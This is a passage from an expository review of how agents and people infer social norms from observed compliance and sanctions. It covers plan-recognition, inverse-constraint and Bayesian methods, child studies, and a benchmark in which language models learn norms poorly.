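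Evidence from what people avoid and what they always do is most plentiful where almost everyone complies, which is where sanctions are rarest. It also involves no delay, and Divya can use it without knowing what a turned back means. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* lists checking what people's plans avoid as one way to detect prohibitions without enforcement, citing a method from Oren and Meneguzzi.

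### Comparing what people did with what they could have done

Oren and Meneguzzi give their agent a plan library, which contains the tasks that members of the society carry out and the ways to break each task into smaller ones. For example, flying somewhere consists of buying a ticket, going to the airport and taking the flight, and people can go to the airport by bicycle, car or public transport. When the agent sees a series of actions, it works out which task they belong to. Inferring an agent's goal and plan from its actions in this way is called plan recognition.

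The basic algorithm repeats five steps for each run, meaning each occasion on which somebody carries out a task:

1. It recognises the plan that the person followed.
2. It marks everything the person did, and every state they passed through, as possibly obligatory for that task and definitely not forbidden.
3. It generates all the other plans that start in the same place and achieve the same goal.
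4. It marks whatever appears in those plans, but not in the actual one, as possibly forbidden.
5. It prunes both lists. An option stops being possibly forbidden once anyone has used it for that task, and a step stops being possibly obligatory once anyone has completed the task without it.

Oren and Meneguzzi's example is a trip from Aberdeen to Paris in a society that forbids travellers to pass through London. Suppose that people can change planes in London, Amsterdam or Dublin, and that the agent watches several travellers. The table shows the agent's lists of stopovers after each observation.

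| What the agent sees | Possibly forbidden | Possibly obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| One traveller changes in Amsterdam | London, Dublin | Amsterdam |
| Another changes in Dublin | London | none |
| Another breaks the norm and changes in London | none | none |
| The next 1,000 avoid London | none | none |

After two trips, the agent has found the right prohibition without seeing a violation or a sanction. But it records each candidate norm under the task it recognised, so it has found the prohibition only for trips from Aberdeen to Paris. To learn that the prohibition covers all trips, it would have to see people avoid London on trips to other places too.

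The third traveller's stop in London makes the result wrong. The basic algorithm assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm, so it treats a single stop there as proof that stopping is allowed. That conclusion stands even after 1,000 travellers have gone another way. Similarly, one customer who leaves without tipping permanently removes tipping from the list of obligations. Oren and Meneguzzi describe the method as the dual of learning from violation signals, because it is accurate only when there are no violations.

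### Counting instead of ruling out

Oren and Meneguzzi handle violations by replacing the lists with counts. For each candidate norm, the agent counts the runs that fit it and the runs that don't, and accepts the norm if the ratio of the first count to the second exceeds a threshold. Suppose 60 out of 100 travellers change in Amsterdam, 37 in Dublin and 3 in London. The count for a ban on London is 97 to 3, a ratio of about 32. For Dublin it is 63 to 37, or 1.7, and for Amsterdam it is 40 to 60, or 0.7. With a threshold of 10, the agent accepts only the ban on London, despite the three violations.

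The result depends on the threshold, for which Oren and Meneguzzi suggest no value. With a threshold of 1, the agent would also conclude that Dublin is forbidden. The agent treats any option that nobody has ever used as possibly forbidden, even if nobody has had occasion to use it, so it starts with a very long list of possible prohibitions.

The published pseudocode seems to be incomplete for obligations. It adds to the count in favour of an obligation whenever somebody takes a step, but never adds to the count against it. The agent would therefore keep almost every step anyone had ever taken as a possible obligation. The pseudocode also needs to count people who complete the task without that step as evidence against the obligation.

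Even with this correction, the counts do not show why people avoid something. If high fares keep all but 3 in 100 travellers from changing planes in Reykjavik, the count for a ban on Reykjavik is also 97 to 3. A sanction would distinguish the two cases, since somebody might rebuke a traveller for stopping in London but not for paying too much.

### Avoidance without a norm

Agents may avoid an option for several reasons other than a prohibition. One is high cost, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can lead a learner to infer false norms. Another is that agents can get in each other's way. If a crowd is blocking one gate of the park, visitors will use another, and a newcomer who doesn't consider the crowd may think that the first gate is forbidden.

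Habit is harder to rule out, because a habit can be as regular as a norm. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest that some of the surplus obligations their algorithm finds may be informal conventions. A newcomer who wants to avoid giving offence can follow these conventions with little trouble. She would do more harm if she also tried to enforce them, for example by scolding a visitor for sitting on a bench that the regulars avoid only because it wobbles.

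People may also fail to use an option because they don't know about it. The algorithm assumes that everybody has the same plan library, but a newcomer with a good map might know a short cut that none of the regulars have discovered. To her, they would all seem to be avoiding it. More observation won't correct this mistake, since the regulars won't use a short cut they don't know about.

With too few runs, the algorithm produces false obligations. After a single trip, it treats every step the traveller took as possibly obligatory. Further trips rule out the steps that people vary, but less popular alternatives can take many trips to appear. If 5% of travellers use a permitted airport, the agent has to watch about 60 trips for a 95% chance of seeing anyone use it. Some false obligations never go away. Every traveller to Paris arrives in Paris, so arriving there always looks obligatory. Oren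 and Meneguzzi intend to filter out steps that have no alternative.

A forbidden place can also make other places look forbidden. Suppose a norm bans visitors from the only bridge to an island. Nobody ever goes to the island, so the agent concludes that the island is forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi reply that this makes no practical difference, because an agent that complies with the real norm couldn't get there anyway. But if a ferry service started, the agent would stay away from the island even though visiting it is allowed.

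### What happens when the observer misses part of the plan

The method also requires the observer to know people's goals and the plans available to them. Oren and Meneguzzi provide little evidence of how well it works when this knowledge is imperfect. They report only one test, an unpublished trial on a simulated road network. The agent identified the norms when everyone complied, but found many false obligations when it had seen few runs. They give no numerical results, and the version they tested did not attach norms to particular tasks.

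Lazzarin, a student of Oren's, tested the idea more thoroughly in *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems* (2013). The simulated road network had 16 junctions and 30 permitted one-way roads, and the program added five random forbidden ones in each of 40 trials. Three drivers travelled between random junctions and never broke the norms. The observer knew the network but not which roads were forbidden. When it recorded every move, it found nearly all five forbidden roads and never wrongly labelled more than two others as forbidden. These few mistakes usually involved the same roads, which drivers hardly used because they were inconvenient.

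The results were much worse when the observer recorded only some of the drivers' positions. It correctly identified 3.7 forbidden roads on average when it saw every second position and 1.4 when it saw every third. When it saw every fourth, it usually found one or none.

Suppose the road from junction 9 to junction 13 is forbidden, and a driver goes from 9 through 10 to 11. An observer who sees the driver only at 9 and 11 can't tell whether he went through 10 or 13. Lazzarin's observer picks one of the possible routes at random. If it picks the wrong one, it records the forbidden road as permitted and never corrects this. One mistake in recognising a plan therefore has the same effect as one violation. The counting version might have limited the damage, but Lazzarin did not test it.

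Lazzarin also tested a simplified version of the method that Savarimuthu and colleagues used in the park. It made almost 11 mistakes per trial, mostly by treating permitted roads as forbidden. When it could adjust its threshold, it made fewer mistakes of this kind but missed more forbidden roads than it found. Lazzarin concludes that plan recognition is the better choice, but the comparison was unfair, as he partly acknowledges. The plan-recognition observer watched drivers who always complied, while the violation-based observer watched drivers who ignored the norms when planning half of their trips. The violation-based observer also knew that somebody had just broken a norm, but not who. It had to suspect the recent moves of all three drivers, whereas the park agent can see whom a bystander is shouting at and can ask a neighbour about its candidate norms. The tests do show that plan recognition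 can work well with complete observation but fails quickly without it.

### How tempting the avoided option was

Research on robots offers a better answer to the objection about cost. Engineers often want a robot to learn what it must not do from safe demonstrations, which contain no violations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which additional constraint would best explain the demonstrations, given what the demonstrators want. The fact that people avoid an option is evidence of a constraint only to the extent that they would otherwise have been likely to use it.

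They assume that people usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a route $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the route, such as the time it saves, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible routes. A constraint removes some routes from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore

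$$C^* = \arg\max_C \; P(\text{routes that } C \text{ rules out})$$

subject to the condition that $C$ rules out none of the routes that people actually took. If the learner would expect 60% of travellers to change in London and 1% in Reykjavik, but nobody does either, a ban on London explains far more than a ban on Reykjavik.

Without further restrictions, the best fit would come from forbidding everything that nobody has done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, such as a ban on one place or one action. Their algorithm adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the most probability, and stops when another would hardly improve the fit. At each stage, the chosen constraints rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*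 (2024) describes a related formulation that explicitly penalises larger constraint sets.

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on 100 simulated trips across a grid of 81 squares. It identified most kinds of constraint correctly but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was on the right, so few trips would have included that move even if it had been allowed. The algorithm's caution prevents many false prohibitions, but it also makes the learner miss norms against things that the people it observes don't want to do anyway. A newcomer with unusual goals, such as a delivery robot in a park full of people strolling, could soon break such a norm.

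In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned which routes people preferred by observing walks through the empty room. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, though it also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A newcomer rarely has this advantage, because she usually arrives when the norm is already in force and can't see how people behaved before. She would have to make a general assumption, such as that people like short routes.

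Obstacles differ from norms, but Scobee and Sastry deliberately treat the two alike, using the same word for a speed limit and for a car engine's maximum acceleration. An agent that only has to behave like everyone else doesn't need to tell obstacles from norms. But to predict whom people will sanction, it has to work out whether visitors stay off a lawn because walking there is forbidden or because it is a swamp.

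The algorithm also requires every demonstration to be free of violations, as Oren and Meneguzzi's basic version does, so a single traveller who stops in London would defeat it. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement in later work. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same formulation, which has since grown into a field of its own. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the learner works out how it would behave under its current estimate of the constraints, then trains a classifier to separate the states it would visit from those the expert visits. The classifier becomes its new constraint. The learner can do this for several tasks at once, which helps to rule out explanations that fit only one of them. If travellers to Paris, Rome and Oslo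 all avoid London, high fares to Paris are unlikely to be the reason.

Most of these methods need to know what the demonstrators want. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead learns preferences and constraints together. It also drops the assumption that all demonstrators want the same thing. It sorts them into groups, learns what each group values, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. For example, if some travellers care about price and others about speed, and neither group ever stops in London, a norm against stopping there is a more plausible explanation than a preference. But a dislike that everybody shared would still look like a constraint.

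These methods may also need many demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses active learning, in which the learner influences which demonstrations it gets, and tests it on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. The method needs no examples of violations, which matters when a violation means a crash. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also aims to learn without such examples. A newcomer could similarly influence what she sees by inviting a regular to race her to the gate. If he runs round the lawn even in a hurry, he probably has a strong reason to keep off it.

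### Children who infer a norm from one action

Young children need far fewer examples than any of these algorithms, but they also infer norms that don't exist. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed three-year-olds an adult doing something odd with an object, such as pushing it along with a piece of wood. A puppet then achieved the same result in a different way. The researchers took protests, such as telling the puppet that this was not how to do it, as a sign that the children had inferred a norm.

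Two experiments each tested 48 children. Some children saw the adult demonstrate the action for them, some saw a stranger do it on purpose nearby, and others saw the stranger do it by accident. Each child had four opportunities to protest, and the table shows how many they used on average.

| How the adult acted | Objects from the adult's own bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated it to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
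| Did it on purpose nearby | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents, but whether the adult was demonstrating the action to them made no significant difference. In the experiment with junk, the researchers had removed every hint of a right way to act, and the adult seemed to be making up the action on the spot. Some children still enforced a norm, even though none existed. However, children didn't protest at most opportunities, perhaps because some were shy.

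These children resemble Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm after a single run, when it treats everything the person did as possibly obligatory, but they are more selective because they mostly disregard accidents. Schmidt and colleagues also doubt that children see a norm in every deliberate action. They think children do so when an action is arbitrary and seems to be done for its own sake. This restriction is sensible because convenience can't explain an action that achieves nothing useful. A stranger who walks straight to the gate may just want to get there, but if he first circles the fountain twice, a newcomer could reasonably wonder whether she should do the same.

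Other studies suggest that children attend closely to what people around them do. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) reports that children infer local norms about helping and sharing from brief exposure to a new environment and adjust their behaviour to match. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (2014) reports that young children gave more weight to what a group did than to how it reacted.

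### Language models among people who mostly comply

Language models do almost the opposite. In NormGym, Li and colleagues' test environment, a newcomer mostly sees compliance. The scripted members take the shortest route that the hidden norm allows, so their detours are the kind of evidence that Scobee and Sastry's method uses. The newcomer can see where the members end up, though it isn't told their destinations in advance.

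Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families. The newcomer learns one of them in a simulated café while pursuing its own goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It then uses its final belief about the norm in new tests, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a library. In each test, an agent that took the shortest path would break the norm. A test counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes its task without any violations. The table shows the percentage of joint successes in the café.

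| Family | Example of a norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 |
| Procedure | move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Coordination | queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 88 |
| Allocation | seats fill from left to right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 67 |
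| All | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 88 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so its difficulty was with the norms. Most of what it learned in the café carried over to the other settings, since its joint success fell only to 51.3% there. Four smaller models with public weights scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

The design of the newcomer's memory may partly explain why the models learned so little from compliance. It held only the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps with a sanction, so it kept older evidence of violations but not of compliance. But this can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 173 permitted moves that contradicted its belief. These took place over 56 steps, or about three per step, so around thirty of them would have been in its memory at any time.

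The models' final beliefs also included many norms that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues split these beliefs into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm. For example, it might describe a queue correctly and then add that nobody may walk near the doors. Another 29% only repeated its instructions.

In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol would mistake a harmless habit for a norm. They took eight norms that the model had learned perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an additional habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms. It did worse on two norms that banned a particular door, and for one of them it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way. The model did better than the newcomers that copied individual members' habits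 in Wynn and colleagues' experiments, but Li and colleagues tested only norms that were already easy for it.

The human score of 88% is not comparable with the models' scores, which are averages over all their tests. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best result for each. They wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do. An average person might do much worse than 88%.

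Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. The model became much better at the exercises themselves. For example, its accuracy rose from 17% to 47% at picking the right norm from a list, and from 53% to 80% at judging whether an action was a violation. But after training on the list exercise, its joint success at learning a new norm by taking part was only 3.9%. A larger model might benefit more.

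NormGym also removes all three obstacles to learning from sanctions, because at least one agent in the café keeps breaking the norm and every violation draws an immediate, unmistakable sanction. Rare, late or unfamiliar sanctions therefore can't explain the models' failures, and the models would probably score lower in a society that had them. Without the guaranteed violator, a newcomer would see only compliance until it broke the norm itself. The tested models would then have to rely almost entirely on their own violations, although other agents' detours would still be evidence of the norm.

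## Combining compliant behaviour and sanctions in one estimate

A learner that only watches what travellers avoid can't tell whether their choices are due to a norm against stopping in London or to high fares to Reykjavik. Where people behave well, a learner that relies only on sanctions may have to wait a very long time to see one. Cranefield and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in a single estimate, borrowing from the park agent and the plan-recognition method.

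### Two ratios for every trip

After each trip that it observes, the learner multiplies the odds of each candidate norm, compared with there being no norms, by two likelihood ratios:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{signals} \mid \text{norm})}{P(\text{signals} \mid \text{no norms})} \times \frac{P(\text{route} \mid \text{norm})}{P(\text{route} \mid \text{no norms})}$$

The signal ratio is the one behind the earlier figures for rare violations: about 98 for a sanctioned violation, 0.02 for an ignored one and 1 for a compliant step. The route ratio requires the learner to know where the traveller started, where they were going and which routes they could have taken. It also requires a model of how people choose. Cranefield and colleagues assume that a traveller first decides whether to respect the norms, and does so with probability $c$, the compliance rate. A traveller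 who respects them picks at random among the permitted routes, and one who doesn't picks at random among all routes. The probability of seeing a stretch of route $o$ is then

$$P(o \mid \text{norm}) = c\,\frac{W(\text{permitted routes containing } o)}{W(\text{permitted routes})} + (1-c)\,\frac{W(\text{routes containing } o)}{W(\text{all routes})}$$

where $W$ is the total weight of the routes in question. The weights can represent preferences or expense, although the experiments gave every route the same weight. If there are no norms, the probability is just the last fraction.

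The ratio is simple when the learner sees the whole route. Let $f$ be the share of travellers who would take a forbidden route if it were allowed. Seeing a permitted route multiplies the odds by $c/(1-f) + (1-c)$, and seeing a forbidden one multiplies them by $1-c$.

### What compliant visitors are worth

Suppose two equally good routes lead from the fountain to the gate, one along a path and one across the lawn. Divya assumes 99% compliance. Without a norm, half the visitors would cross the lawn, so each visitor who takes the path multiplies the odds of a norm against crossing by 0.99/0.5 + 0.01 = 1.99. Ten such visitors multiply the odds by about 970, raising them from 1:2 to nearly 490:1. If Divya had used only signals, she would have learned nothing from these ten visitors.

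If the lawn is so muddy that only 2% of visitors would cross it even if crossing were allowed, each visitor who stays on the path multiplies the odds by 1.02, and ten multiply them by about 1.2. Divya would need to watch about 340 visitors to learn as much as she learned from ten when the lawn was dry.

Now suppose a visitor crosses the dry lawn and a bystander shouts at him. The crossing multiplies the odds that the norm holds by 0.01 and the shout multiplies them by 98, so together they leave the odds almost unchanged. This is because a crossing followed by a shout is about equally likely with or without the norm. If the norm holds, about 1 visitor in 200 crosses the lawn, and nearly all of those who cross get shouted at. If there is no norm, half the visitors cross and 1 in 100 of them gets shouted at for some unrelated reason, which is also 1 visitor in 200.

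At 99% compliance, then, Divya learns almost entirely from people who comply. The shout still matters, because without it the crossing would have divided the odds by about 5,000 and cancelled the evidence from a dozen compliant visitors. Sanctions provide stronger evidence for the norm where compliance is lower, as these multipliers for the dry lawn show.

| Assumed compliance rate | Visitor takes the path | Crosses and is sanctioned | Crosses and is ignored |
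|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.99 | 1 | 1/5,000 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 10 | 1/500 |
| 70% | 1.70 | 29 | 1/170 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 49 | 1/100 |

At 70% compliance, about 15 visitors in 100 cross the lawn, and the response to them provides roughly half of the evidence for the norm, measured in log odds. The result also depends on how often people shout for unrelated reasons. If they did so after only 1 step in 1,000, a crossing that drew a shout would multiply the odds by about 10 even at 99% compliance.

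Divya cannot tell some candidate norms apart however much she watches. A ban on crossing the lawn and an obligation to take the path rule out the same trips, so each ratio is always the same for both norms. This is why Cranefield and colleagues compare each candidate with "no norms" rather than with the other candidates. Mistaking one norm for the other does no harm while the lawn and the path are the only routes. If the park opened a third route and the real norm was only the ban, a visitor who believed in the obligation would avoid the new route unnecessarily.

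### How well the combination worked

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random graph of 35 nodes with seven real norms. Cranefield and Dhiman later counted 1,932 candidate norms on this graph in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021). The learner adopted the candidates with the highest odds, usually 18, even if some were less likely than the hypothesis that there were no norms. It then made plans that complied with all the norms it had adopted.

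The team measured the learner's behaviour instead of checking its list of norms. Precision was the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and recall was the share of truly compliant plans that the learner's norms allowed. The team compared the method with plan recognition and with the data-mining approach from the park and restaurant scenarios, repeating each test 50 times. The table gives the average precision and recall, in percent, after 20 observed trips.

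| Trips that disregard the norms | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

(The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.01%, but its table and its other settings imply 1%.)

The Bayesian method easily performs best, but this does not show that the older methods failed because violations were too rare or too common. Data mining learns from sanctions, so it should have improved as violations became more frequent, but it got worse. At the higher violation rates it inferred about 17 norms instead of 8, and these ruled out practically every plan that the real norms allowed. Plan recognition scored zero even at a 1% violation rate, which should have suited it best.

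The experiment's settings may have put plan recognition at a disadvantage. Cranefield and colleagues ran its counting version with a threshold of 0.5. If this is the ratio that Oren and Meneguzzi describe, the learner accepts a norm even when twice as many trips contradict it as fit it. In the earlier example of 100 travellers to Paris, a learner with that threshold would have inferred bans on all three stopovers. The real norms were also written in the Bayesian learner's language, which the older methods do not share. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and reply that they measured compliant behaviour, not the norms. This only partly answers the objection, since an agent whose method can't express a norm will also have trouble complying with it.

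At the 1% rate, the Bayesian learner's recall rose from 43% after one trip to 96% after twenty, but its precision only rose from 63% to 65%. It mostly learned what it was allowed to do. About a third of its plans would still have broken a norm, which is a lot for a newcomer who wants to avoid giving offence. In a talk on this work, *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, Cranefield gives a more favourable range for the simulations, with 70% to 99% of behaviour complying.

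It is also unclear how much the sanctions helped. The team ran the learner with and without them, and the difference was larger when 30% of trips disregarded the norms, as the calculation above would suggest. According to the paper's results, sanctions improved precision in that case but reduced recall, possibly because unrelated punishments led the learner to avoid permitted plans. According to its conclusion, however, sanctions substantially improve recall. The results are more believable because they describe the measurements directly and offer a possible mechanism.

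### When the assumed compliance rate is wrong

All these calculations need a compliance rate, which a newcomer has to guess. Suppose that 97 of 100 travellers to Paris avoid London and 3 stop there, and that 10% would stop there if nothing forbade it. If a learner assumes 99% compliance, three stops are so unlikely under a norm that it lowers its odds of a norm by a factor of 40. A learner who assumes 70% compliance raises its odds by a factor of 39. The 70% assumption fits the observations because if 30% of travellers disregard the norm and a tenth of those stop in London, 3 in 100 will stop there.

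The next table adds the signals, with the same near-perfect enforcement as before.

| What happened after the three stops | Odds if assuming 99% | Odds if assuming 70% |
|---|---|---|
| The learner could not see | divided by 40 | multiplied by 39 |
| Somebody rebuked all three | multiplied by 23,000 | multiplied by 36 million |
| Nobody rebuked any of them | divided by 5 million | divided by 3,300 |

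Three rebukes are enough to bring both learners to the right answer. Sanctions therefore protect the estimate from a bad guess about compliance, which may be the best argument for combining the two kinds of evidence. They also help the learner distinguish London from Reykjavik. If nobody objects to three stops in Reykjavik, the learner can conclude that a norm there is very unlikely, even if it wrongly thinks that 10% of travellers would otherwise go there.

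A learner that can't see sanctions could at least avoid committing to one compliance rate. If it gives 99% and 70% equal weight and averages the two likelihoods, the odds of the London norm rise by a factor of about 19, half of what the better guess would have given. But a learner that treats low compliance as plausible can explain almost any option's unpopularity as the effect of a ban that people often break.

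Assuming a compliance rate below the true one mostly slows learning. With the two equally good routes, ten visitors on the path multiply the odds by 58 if Divya assumes 50% compliance and by 970 if she assumes 99%. A factor of 58 is still strong evidence, so a newcomer who is unsure of the rate should probably guess low.

The model also gives every person the same chance of complying and of sanctioning. Cranefield and colleagues suggest adding trust, so that the learner expects trustworthy agents to comply and gives less weight to an agent who keeps sanctioning them. The weight given to silence should also depend on who stays silent. In experiments by Radkani and colleagues, participants learned more about whether an act was wrong when the offender's competitor did not punish it than when an ally did not, because a competitor had a reason to punish even if the act was not wrong.

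### Searching for norms without a list

The 2016 method needs a complete list of candidate norms, which is impractical if norms can have conditions and exceptions. Cranefield and Dhiman replace the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of parts. Their simulated robot arm clears coloured blocks from a table with three zones. The grammar can produce a norm such as "after putting a red block in zone 1, put the next block in zone 2", and add further conditions without limit. It also sets the learner's starting beliefs: it gives "no norm" a probability of one half, and gives higher probability to short, general norms than to long, specific ones.

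The learner explores this endless set by a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. It generates a random norm from the grammar.
2. It replaces a randomly chosen part of that norm with a new part.
3. It compares how well the two versions explain the observed behaviour and how probable the grammar makes them.
4. It moves to the new version with a probability that depends on this comparison, and then repeats the process from step 2.

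Over a long search, the learner should visit each norm about as often as the evidence justifies. The likelihood mixes compliant and unconstrained choices in the same way as the 2016 formula, but it uses no sanctions in the robot test.

The hidden norm in that test was the rule about red blocks, with an exception that allowed square blocks in zone 3. The true norm, or an equivalent one, was the most probable when at most about 25% of the robot's runs disregarded it. Beyond that, "no norm" sometimes explained the behaviour better. The learner could still behave fairly well without the right norm. Even when 55% of runs disregarded the true norm, about 82% of the behaviour allowed by the norm that the search visited most often also complied with the true one.

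These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Cranefield and Dhiman assume that the observer knows the rate of disregard or has estimated it accurately. Their searches also did not converge, so the visiting frequencies are not reliable probabilities. On the 35-node graph, the search did about as well as the 2016 method at the 1% rate and a few points worse at 30%.

### Behaviour that self-interest does not explain

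Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, do without the list of routes. Their agents live in a Markov game, a simulated world that changes step by step with everyone's actions. They gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. A newcomer assumes that all the others share one set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. When several of them pass up something they would want, a shared norm explains this better than each of them having unusual tastes.

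To judge a candidate norm $\nu$, the newcomer works out how valuable each action $a$ would be to somebody who obeyed that norm. It then assumes that people usually, but not always, choose valuable actions:

$$P(a \mid s, \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action, including what the agent would lose by breaking the norm. Scobee and Sastry use the same exponential rule for routes. Suppose an agent walks past an apple on somebody else's land when picking it would have been worth 3 more than walking on. Without a norm against picking it, the agent would have walked past only about 5% of the time, so this observation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 21. If picking the apple would have been worth only 1 more, the odds are multiplied by 3.7.

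In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed five norms, including one against going near apples on others' land and one requiring cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer considered 68 candidate norms and usually became confident of most of the real ones. Oldenburg and Tan made this easier by making the experienced agents completely certain of the norms and letting the newcomer see everything.

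The newcomer had trouble learning that the farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the obligation, and after 300 steps gave it a probability of only 40% on average. Somebody who sees a man run after a waiter with a tip would conclude that tipping is expected. Oldenburg and Tan accept that a better learner should distinguish a failure to comply from the absence of an obligation.

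False norms were a bigger problem. By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. When the others followed just one norm, only 6% of the accepted rules were real. These averages imply roughly nine false rules in either case. Watching for longer did not help. With five real norms, the share of accepted rules that were real fell from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

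Newcomers learned some false rules because certain situations never arose. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and newcomers concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Oldenburg and Tan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Other false rules overlapped with real ones. If cleaners must act when the river is 30% dirty, their behaviour also fits a rule that starts at 40%. A careful learner would see that the 30% rule already explains the cleaning, so there is no evidence for the 40% rule. The newcomers judged each rule separately to save computation, so they accepted both. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) also notes that learners of this type can acquire useless or even irrational norms, and modifies the Bayesian update with adaptive learning rates.

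Nobody in these experiments sanctioned anybody, which limits what the newcomer could learn. If violations had been punished, a single unpunished trip through a filthy river would have shown the newcomer that there was no ban on moving, but only if it treated the absence of punishment as evidence. Oldenburg and Tan say that their framework could include sanctions, both as evidence of a norm and as a motive to follow it.

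The lack of sanctions may also have contributed to some norms disappearing. In another experiment, agents died and were replaced by newcomers. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everybody followed it in view of everybody else. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a newcomer might have only one agent to learn it from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through, which gave the others less to learn from. If the others had seen them rebuked for this, they might have learned that the obligation still held.

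### How people weigh the two kinds of evidence

People seem to combine evidence from compliance and sanctions when they infer norms. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, told 200 Americans about somebody who left a tray on a restaurant table and somebody else who dropped paper in the street. Participants judged a norm less likely once they learned of the act, and more likely again if an onlooker asked the person to put it right. Their judgements moved in the same directions as the odds in Divya's park, which fall when a visitor crosses the lawn and recover after the shout.

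Tan and Ong compared several models of how participants reasoned. The model that did best on average included a norm's effect on both what people want and what they do. Its predictions correlated with participants' judgements at 0.94. Two other models came close, at 0.93 and 0.91, and both did better in the tray scenario. A model that left out desires did much worse, at 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for litter, so participants were evidently considering what people would have wanted to do anyway. Many participants were sure from the start that the norms existed, which made it hard to measure what they learned from compliance.

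Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* by using cartoon characters whose norms nobody could know in advance. Participants began undecided about whether, for example, a group had a norm of moving in straight lines. In one experiment, 32 participants thought a norm unlikely when they saw 25% of members move in straight lines, were undecided at 50%, and thought it likely at 75% and 100%.

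The result at 75% suggests that these participants did not expect near-perfect compliance. Suppose a group has four members, and half of them would move in straight lines even without a norm. If three do so and one doesn't, an observer who assumes 99% compliance should divide the odds of a norm by about 13, while one who assumes 70% should multiply them by about 1.5. People may have learned that norms have exceptions.

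Duan and colleagues conclude that people update their beliefs in a Bayesian way, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that compliance matters. A simpler model that only tracked frequencies also predicted the judgements, except in a stricter test that allowed for differences between conditions. The Bayesian model did better in that test, but the 95% interval for its effect narrowly included zero.

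The language models that Li and colleagues tested hardly used compliance at all, although in a law-abiding society it should provide most of the evidence. With the joint update, the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiments would also have quickly dropped the individual habits they copied. If one member writes in lower case and another doesn't, every normally capitalised message that still gets a full answer counts as an ignored violation of the supposed lower-case norm. At 99% compliance, each such message divides the odds that the norm exists by about 5,000.

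## Asking members, explaining sanctions and keeping minor rules

A newcomer who only watches has to wait until somebody breaks a norm, or until enough people have passed up a tempting option. The members of a society can shorten this wait by answering her questions, explaining their sanctions, or keeping minor rules that people enforce in public every day.

### Asking about a suspected norm

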